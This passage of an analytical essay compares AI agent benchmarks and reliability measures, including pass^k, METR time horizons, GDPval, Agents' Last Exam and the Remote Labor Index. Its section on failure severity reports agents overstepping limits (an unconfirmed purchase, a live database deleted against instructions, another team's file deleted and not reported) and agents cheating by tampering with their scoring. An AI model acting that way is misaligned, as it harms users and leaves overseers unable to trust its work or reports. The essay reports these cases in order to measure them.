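Two common scores for repeated runs are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can test several programs and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where an agent handles the same kind of request repeatedly and has to get it right each time.

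Suppose two agents both have an average success rate of 90%. The first has a 90% chance of completing each task. The second always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| | 90% chance on every task | Always does the same 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight tries (pass@8) | almost 100% | 90% |
| Success in all eight tries (pass^8) | 0.9<sup>8</sup> ≈ 43% | 90% |

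The first agent is more useful if failures are easy to spot, because trying again will usually fix them. The second is much better if nobody checks the results, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it, while the first agent could fail on any task.

To estimate both measures, researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. With C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, the estimates for one task are

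pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. For a task with eight successes in ten runs, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%, and pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%.

In τ-bench, the agent works for a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes orders with ready-made functions, so it doesn't operate a screen. It also has to follow the company's written rules. In one task, a customer wants to exchange two items, but the shop allows only one exchange per order. The agent exchanged the first item straight away, so it could not exchange the second.

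In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all eight attempts. The drop would have been much steeper, to about 2% (0.61<sup>8</sup>), if every task had had the same 61% chance of success on each attempt. GPT-4o must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

The speed tests by Aggarwal and colleagues allow a similar calculation for a current agent that does use a screen. GPT-6 Astra fully completed 87.2% of their OSWorld tasks in one attempt and 88.0% in five. If those figures come from five runs of each of the 50 tasks, then:

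- successful runs: 0.872 × 250 = 218
- tasks passed at least once: 0.88 × 50 = 44
- runs of those 44 tasks: 44 × 5 = 220, of which only 2 failed
- tasks passed all five times: 42 or 43, which is 84% or 86%

So GPT-6 Astra behaves almost exactly like the second agent in the table. It failed the other six tasks every time. Epoch AI considers about 10% of OSWorld's tasks invalid, so some of these six may be impossible to pass honestly.

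### Did reliability rise as fast as accuracy?

Success on repeated runs is only part of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers assess aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors, and settled on four dimensions:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by a similar route and at a similar cost.
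- **Robustness:** whether it copes when a tool fails, data arrives in a different format or the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it can tell its successes from its failures.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules while doing a task, and how much harm that does.

Rabanser and colleagues measured these with 12 metrics on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, whose questions require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The other 24 airline tasks were left out because they contained errors. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random,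 changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

They measure consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task the agent passes half the time scores 0, and one it always passes or always fails scores 1. The two agents in the table above would score 0.64 and 1, despite the same accuracy. GPT-6 Astra would score about 0.97 or 0.98 on the 50 OSWorld tasks.

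Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. All the models remained inconsistent from run to run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents coped well when tools failed, but many did worse when a request was reworded.

Newer models' stated confidence was closer, on average, to their actual accuracy. But it was not much better at distinguishing wrong GAIA answers from right ones, and for some of the most recent models it was worse. A model can improve on the first measure without improving on the second. For example, if an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% of them right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

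The overall score probably understates the progress that matters to most users. Only a ninth of it depends on whether the agent gets consistent results. Another two ninths depend on whether it takes the same route and uses the same resources each time, which many users may not care about. Most models were already close to the maximum for coping with tool failures, so they had little room to improve there. The overall score also excludes safety, where recent models did markedly better.

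But the inconsistent results are a real problem, and they seem hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect repeatability. GPT-6 Astra is newer than any of the 15 models, which may explain some of the difference, but the tasks may explain more. OSWorld's tasks are mostly short and developers have had two years to practise on them, whereas GAIA's are open-ended. Neither benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used tests clicking through desktop software, so their study is only indirect evidence about computer use.

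### How long a task can be

Reliability also depends on the length of the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a measure called the time horizon. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
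2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard a task is. It isn't how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

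The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Cutting its failures from one in two to one in five would therefore have meant giving it tasks less than a fifth as long. Even 80% reliability is low for work that nobody checks. If GPT-5's curve kept its shape, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the results.

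A 50% horizon also describes average success across tasks of that length, and an agent may pass some of them every time and fail others every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always failed on about a third, had mixed results on another third and always succeeded on the rest. That last share is well below its average success rate but far above what it would be if every attempt had an independent 50% chance.

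Horizons have grown quickly since then. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information, the update puts GPT-6 Astra at tasks that take a person about a work week. The length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still held, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about 7 hours at 80%.

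These long horizons are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and often had to estimate the human times. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The November update adds longer tasks.

The human times are a weak point too. METR's participants were professionals who averaged about five years of experience, but they were new to each task. Some gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*. METR leaves those failures out of its averages. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the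 analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is also less certain, because if its success rate hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, a slightly better or worse result could move that horizon a long way.

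### From software tasks to office software

METR's tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a work-week horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a week of office work. METR has studied other domains and found that horizons grow at similar rates but from different starting points. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

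OSWorld 2.0 suggests that agents are much worse at computer use than at software tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed no more than a quarter of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, so its 50% horizon on OSWorld 2.0 must be shorter than 45 minutes. Its predecessor's horizon on METR's software tasks was 12 hours, at least 16 times as long. Even the bottom of the interval for that estimate, 5.3 hours, is at least 7 times as long. The scoring probably accounts for some of this gap, because OSWorld 2.0 requires an agent to meet about 27 separate checkpoints.

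METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that scores dropped substantially when the work was scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

Figures from AI companies point the same way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam reconstructed the benchmark figures from another index of AI ability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the reconstruction alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

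### How bad the failures are

Two agents can fail equally often but do very different amounts of damage. A badly formatted table takes the user a minute to fix. Rabanser and colleagues describe two more serious failures from 2025. OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after being told not to.

To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1. Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits minor violations in 10% of its tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.975, as one that commits serious violations in 2.5%, though most employers would much prefer the first. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score for a similar reason, because averaging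 would hide rare disasters. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

In OpenAI's test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI's automatic review of the agent's actions cut the failure rate of the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 22.0% to 4.3%, and that of GPT-6 Astra from 2.4% to 1.8%. So a company that can't use the safest model can still remove most of the risk measured here by adding a good safeguard to the harness.

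Agents can also cheat, for example by tampering with whatever scores their work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, according to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, without reporting it.

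Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for the best score in Aggarwal and colleagues' speed tests at about a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's cost, so anyone choosing an agent by success rate and price would probably pick it. Gray Swan's scenarios may offer more chances to cheat than ordinary office work does, so 62.8% isn't a forecast for everyday use, but the difference between the models is still too large to ignore.

There is no good measure of how often serious failures happen in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model rated 3.4% of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and about 79% as minor or negligible. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many runs had no incident. People are also more likely to post about serious failures than minor ones,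 so the share of severe incidents may be too high.

### People are inconsistent too

People clearly aren't perfectly consistent, so it would be unfair to demand that agents be. The students who set OSWorld's human score often made careless mistakes in repetitive work, and half of the human failures on WebArena were slips.

But hardly any benchmark has measured how consistent people are. The human scores on OSWorld and WebArena appear to rest on a single attempt per task. The only person who did the ComponentBench tasks did each one twice, but Guan and colleagues used the repeat to get a faster time. METR often has several people attempt the same task, and their speeds differ a lot. ErnestScribbler calculates that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3. But this describes differences between people, not how much one person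 varies from day to day.

People remember tasks they have already done, so repeated runs for humans should use a different person each time. A human pass^k would then be the chance that *k* people picked at random all succeed. In OSWorld, students completed 72.4% of tasks on average. The chance that five students would all complete a task is therefore between about 20% (0.724<sup>5</sup>), if every task was equally hard, and 72.4%, if they all succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

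GPT-6 Astra's 84% or 86% over five runs is above even the upper limit, so it is probably more consistent than a group of capable newcomers on short tasks in unfamiliar software. But with only 50 tasks, the lead is barely larger than chance could explain, and the agent benefited from the repaired version of OSWorld. No comparable figures exist for tasks that take an hour or more, where agents fail much more often and people's consistency is unknown.

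Different people get stuck on different things, so five students would probably complete noticeably more tasks between them than one would alone. A person who is stuck can often get help from a colleague, whereas GPT-6 Astra gained almost nothing from extra attempts.

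## GDPval and Agents' Last Exam: professional tasks with set instructions

GDPval and Agents' Last Exam both use tasks that professionals took from their own work, but the same model can get very different results on them. GPT-5.5's work beat or tied an experienced professional's in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but the model fully completed only 24% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam. GDPval is strong evidence that models can match professionals when the instructions are complete and the result is a file. It is much weaker evidence that they can operate a computer, because they can produce those files with code.

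### Files in, a deliverable out

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. They include lawyers, nurses and software developers, as well as order clerks, concierges and recreation workers. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose up to five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with more weight on frequent and important tasks.

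The people who wrote the 1,320 tasks had worked in their occupation for 14 years on average. Each task consists of a request, usually with some files, and a deliverable such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a branded PDF guide to booking guest accommodation. In another, a sound technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor labelled. OpenAI uses a public subset of 220 tasks for scoring, five per occupation. The median task in this subset takes a professional five hours, and the longest takes 100 hours.

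The grading is a blind pairwise comparison. Another professional from the same occupation gets the request, the files and unlabelled deliverables from a person and from models, and ranks the deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the first results, each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding wasn't perfect, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

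### What "wins or ties" means

In October 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues originally described this as just over half, then corrected it to just under half in a later version of the paper. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* put the top model at roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These seem to be the newest published comparisons with people. The results tables in OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra did not include GDPval.

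The poster treats 50% as the line for parity, but that is too low if there are ties. Suppose a share *t* of comparisons are ties, and the model and the professional each win half of the rest. The model's rate of wins or ties is then

(1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = (1 + *t*)/2.

If 20% of comparisons are ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 60%, and a model that scored 50% would win 30% and lose 50%. Epoch AI charts only wins by default, which has the opposite problem, because a model that tied every comparison would score zero.

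The choice hardly matters for GPT-5.5. The professional's work won only 15.1% of the comparisons, so GPT-5.5 won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties.

### The case for GDPval

Unlike most of the desktop tests, GDPval directly compares models with people who do the work for a living. Most people would do worse than these professionals on the same tasks, so a model that matches the professionals is almost certainly better at those tasks than the average person. The result also doesn't depend on one company, since an Anthropic model scored above 80% on a test that OpenAI designed.

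It also supplies a measurement that is hard to find elsewhere, the time it takes to check a model's work. Graders needed 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable that would take a professional 404 minutes to make. Patwardhan and colleagues use this to estimate how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once and redoes the work whenever the result isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

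where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the share of the model's work that the expert keeps, and *H* is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, they set *w* to its win rate of 39%:

- GPT-5: 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, a saving of 11%
- GPT-5.5, if *M* and *R* stay the same and the expert keeps 84.9%: 4.5 + 109 + 0.151 × 404 ≈ 175 minutes, a saving of 57%

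The second line is only an illustration, but it shows how much time a higher success rate saves when checking is slow. At that rate, checking takes more than half of the remaining time. Using GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, made the expert slower.

### What the format leaves out

GDPval's instructions contain everything the model needs. Professionals who graded the tasks considered 89% of them well specified, meaning about as clear as a real request. But Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people often have to work out what a task involves before they can start. To test how a model handles this, they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

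The model also gets one attempt and can't ask anyone a question. The request stays the same throughout, whereas in OSWorld 2.0's purchase orders the manager changes it halfway through. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, communication with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. That excludes much of what people do at work. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reports a survey of 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers, who spent only 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs. They spent the rest on activities such as meetings, communication, administration and learning.

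The graders' average agreement was only 71%, on a scale where picking winners at random would give 50%. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost, they thought it was better than the human version in 23% of cases. Random disagreement pulls scores towards an even split, so it can't explain a result like 84.9%. A shared bias could, for example if most graders are too easily impressed by a neat layout.

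The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that good formatting can win points even when the content is no better. Claude Opus 4.1, the top model in 2025, did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. OpenAI also raised GPT-5's win rate by about 5 points with changes that included telling it to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting. It did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. Layout is still part of the job, though, and a client would be right to reject a PDF full of black squares, however good the text.

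A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as bad or catastrophic. About 3% of the losing deliverables, or at most about 2% of everything GPT-5 produced, were catastrophic, a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5.5's losses were equally severe, about one deliverable in 220 would be catastrophic. At that rate, a user might stop checking the work even though a busy office could still run into a catastrophic error. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't rate the professionals' work for severity, so nobody knows whether people do better.

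GDPval also tests very little use of windows and menus. OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code, with packages installed for editing documents, slides and spreadsheets, so a win doesn't show that the model could have made the same file in Excel.

### Versions graded by models

Paying professionals for more than an hour per comparison is expensive, so OpenAI also built an automatic grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. It was less reliable on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits other evidence that models rate their own output more highly.

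The testing company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval in which models do all the grading. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the first version, in which Gemini 3 Pro compared the work of two models and the results were converted into Elo ratings. In June 2026, a second version replaced the single judge with a panel of three models and set the human professionals' work at about 1000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. A rating above 1000 therefore meant the judges usually preferred the model's work to a person's.

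The current version fixes the scale to a model instead, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of these three could easily be chance. Opus 5.5's lead over DeepSeek's model is large, and implies that the judges would prefer its work about 82% of the time:

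1 / (1 + 10<sup>−266/400</sup>) ≈ 0.82.

But these ratings don't compare the models' work with a person's, so, like Computer Agent Arena's ratings, they can help with choosing between models but can't support a claim that the models match people.

Artificial Analysis no longer includes GDPval-AA in its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The index now uses AA-Briefcase, a set of long business projects with thousands of source files. Each task has pass-or-fail checks, which give an absolute standard, but Artificial Analysis judges the quality of the analysis and presentation by comparing one model's submission with another's.

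### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built *Agents' Last Exam* so that its tasks would be as realistic as GDPval's but a program could score them. More than 250 professionals helped develop the benchmark, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. In June 2026 it had 1,490 tasks, of which 323 were still waiting for a final check. The tasks cover 55 fields of digital work, from legal work to protein design, and each field is broader than a single occupation. About 150 tasks are public, and the rest are private to keep them out of training data.

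The agent works on a Linux or Windows machine and can use the screen, a command line or both. In one task, it simulates how plastic flows into a mould. It has to open a project in the engineering program Moldex3D, apply the settings from a file, run the analysis and report results such as the pressure and cycle time. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.476 out of 1 on this task.

Code does most of the scoring by comparing the agent's files with the expert's. Many tasks have a basic requirement that the work must meet before it earns any points. For example, a path for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would crash into something, however accurate the rest is. When a task needs a model as judge, as with a video clip, the model answers narrow yes-or-no questions. Sun and colleagues rejected tasks that could only be scored by asking a model whether the result looked right. These rules make scoring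 cheap and repeatable, but they favour work with a definite answer. A persuasive memo would be hard to include, and the scripts can make the same kinds of error as other checkers.

The public tasks come in three tiers. The table shows the share of tasks that earned full credit at launch.

| Agent | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | Last-Exam (38 tasks) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
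| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.9% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 12.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

With about 150 tasks, the 95% interval for the top score is roughly 17% to 31%, so the first three agents are too close to rank. The last two rows use the same model in different harnesses.

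Sun and colleagues emphasise that the average agent passed fewer than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier. This figure is less informative than it sounds because they seem to have sorted the tasks at least partly by how agents did on them. They describe the hardest tier as the workflows on which most agents score zero, and the easiest as those that current agents can partly complete. The middle tier has at least one task from each of the 55 fields and is probably the best guide to professional work in general.

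Only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam have graphical software as their main tool, and agents used the screen even less than that suggests because they often wrote a script instead of opening the program a professional would use. Sun and colleagues think this is partly because the agents didn't know the field well enough. They attribute about three quarters of the failures they analysed, all by Claude Code with Opus 4.7, to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. A low score is therefore mostly evidence that agents lack expertise, and doesn't show that they are bad at using a mouse.

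Agents' Last Exam seems to have no human baseline, since the experts' own projects serve only as the answer key. An agent gets at most five hours for a task that may have taken the expert a week. Most adults would surely score close to zero, because they have never simulated an injection mould or designed a protein.

GPT-5.5's scores of 84.9% on GDPval and 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam don't contradict each other, mainly because Agents' Last Exam has no human baseline. GDPval only required its work to be at least as good as one professional's, which could itself have faults. On Agents' Last Exam, its work had to meet every requirement, often in a specialised field, and nobody has measured how often professionals would manage that.

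### What a later score of 59.3% probably means

Scores on Agents' Last Exam are much higher in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra: 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5. It is unclear from the table whether these are shares of tasks completed or average scores that include partial credit.

Fable 5's results suggest the second. At launch, it fully completed 22.0% of the tasks. Its average scores in the three tiers were 63.4%, 34.1% and 5.2%, which gives an overall average of roughly

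(67 × 63.4 + 55 × 34.1 + 38 × 5.2) / 160 ≈ 39.5%.

OpenAI's 48.7% is much closer to the average score of 39.5% than to the 22.0% of tasks completed. The remaining 9 points could come from a different harness, or from OpenAI reporting the best score at any reasoning effort. If the figures include partial credit, and GPT-6 Astra has the same ratio of completed tasks to average score as Fable 5, it completes about a third of the tasks (59.3 × 22.0 / 39.5 ≈ 33%). The true share may be somewhat higher, since better agents tend to leave fewer tasks half finished. GPT-6 Astra's 59.3% is probably not comparable with the launch result of 24.0%.

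### Whose work to test

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that both benchmarks test the wrong work. They object to choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, because AI's effects are very uneven across the economy. They say many tasks already aren't worth the price of a model like Claude Fable 5.2. They would track the best models by testing the fields where those models will matter most.

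The GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. In late November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. These scores are low partly because safety filters block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

The objection is reasonable if the goal is to find out which model is the most capable. It also applies less to GDPval's scores than it may seem, because GDP only determines which sectors are included. Every occupation has five tasks, so concierges count as much as software developers. Patwardhan and colleagues say they started with the largest sectors because they didn't have the resources to cover them all.

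GDPx would be less suitable than GDPval, though, for comparing agents with average computer users. Hardly anyone designs chips, and a model that fails at it may still be better than most people at filling in a form or tidying up a spreadsheet. GDPval's tasks for order clerks and medical secretaries are closer to ordinary work than anything in GDPx, but GDPval leaves out everything people do on a computer outside their jobs. *ShellBench* (2026) is one attempt to fill that gap, with tasks based entirely on requests that real users made for personal reasons.

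## The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects a client would accept

GPT-5.5's work beat or tied a professional's in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of paid freelance projects, its work matched the professional's on only 6.3% of projects. Newer models do much better, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, but agents still fall short of specialists on most of these projects. Hardly any computer user could design a ring, compose music and draw up an electrical plan, so even a low score doesn't show that agents are worse than the average person.

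### Finished work as the standard

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built the benchmark for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for an average of $41 each. The 358 freelancers they recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. These freelancers supplied 550 projects, but many were incomplete or unsuitable. The final set has 240 projects, including some from outside Upwork.

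Scale AI says it chose freelance work because it gives the clearest view of what agents can do on their own. Each project has a written brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few much larger projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture.

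Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and ask whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Each rates it as unacceptable, as good as the professional's, or better, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators accept small flaws in the agent's work if the professional's has similar ones.

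Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects that a professional had completed successfully, so the human result is 100% by design rather than a measured score. Another freelancer given the same brief might well have produced work the evaluators would reject.

### From 6 projects to 99

The best agent at launch, Butterfly Effect's Manus, scored 2.5%. The six projects it passed were fairly cheap, together worth $1,720 of the total of about $144,000. By mid-2026 the best published score had risen to 4.2%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported three higher scores, including 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

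The latest scores come from Anthropic's comparison for the release of Fable 5.2, as quoted in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). We calculated the table's project counts and intervals from the published rates.

| Reported | Agent | Projects passed | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 1–5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | 4–10% |
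| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | 5–13% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 12–21% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% | 16–26% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% | 17–27% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | 35–48% |

Chance can't explain Fable 5.2's lead over the other models, or the rise since launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the model's improvements, and vision probably matters more here than on most tests of office work. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have no published result yet.

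Some reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to the model when only 218 projects were ready for evaluation. A score of 16.1% corresponds to 35 passes out of 218, and would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all 22 missing projects. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official ranking, now lists 15.8%, which fits 38 passes out of 240, so the missing projects presumably added three passes.

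Hinchcliffe notes that the best score has doubled roughly every three months, but warns against assuming that this will continue. Two more doublings would take Fable 5.2's score past 100%, so the score can't keep doubling for long.

### Faults at launch, and a better harness

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that evaluators described in about 400 evaluations. A deliverable could have several.

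| Problem | Share of agents' deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files or unusable formats |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Anyone who opened the files would have noticed most of these problems. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that either didn't look at their work or couldn't judge what they saw. The few successes were mainly in audio, images, writing and data, and included sound effects for a retro video game, a pair of Halloween advertisements and an interactive chart.

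The Center for AI Safety changed the harness considerably before the mid-2026 tests. The agents tested at launch could spend up to $30 per project but spent $2.34 on average, and sessions in Scale AI's computer-use harness ended after an hour by default. The newer agents had up to 24 hours and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for audio, and could use the screen and the command line.

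The new harness also includes a second agent that acts as a critic. It opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The first agent then revises the work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety says this improved the results, which makes sense because many of the early faults were easy to see.

But it reported no result for an older model in the new harness, so it is unknown how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models. It also published no new breakdown of the faults. In the three projects it shows in detail, Fable 5's work looks complete but falls short of professional quality. For example, its engagement ring was far better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded.

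The larger budget makes the agents less of a bargain. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, the fees would have been about $950 for each project that passed ($150 / 0.158), more than the average project's price. The actual fees were lower, because the budget was chosen so that most projects would stay within it. Neither figure includes the cost of finding the projects that passed.

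### A bathroom and six furniture plans

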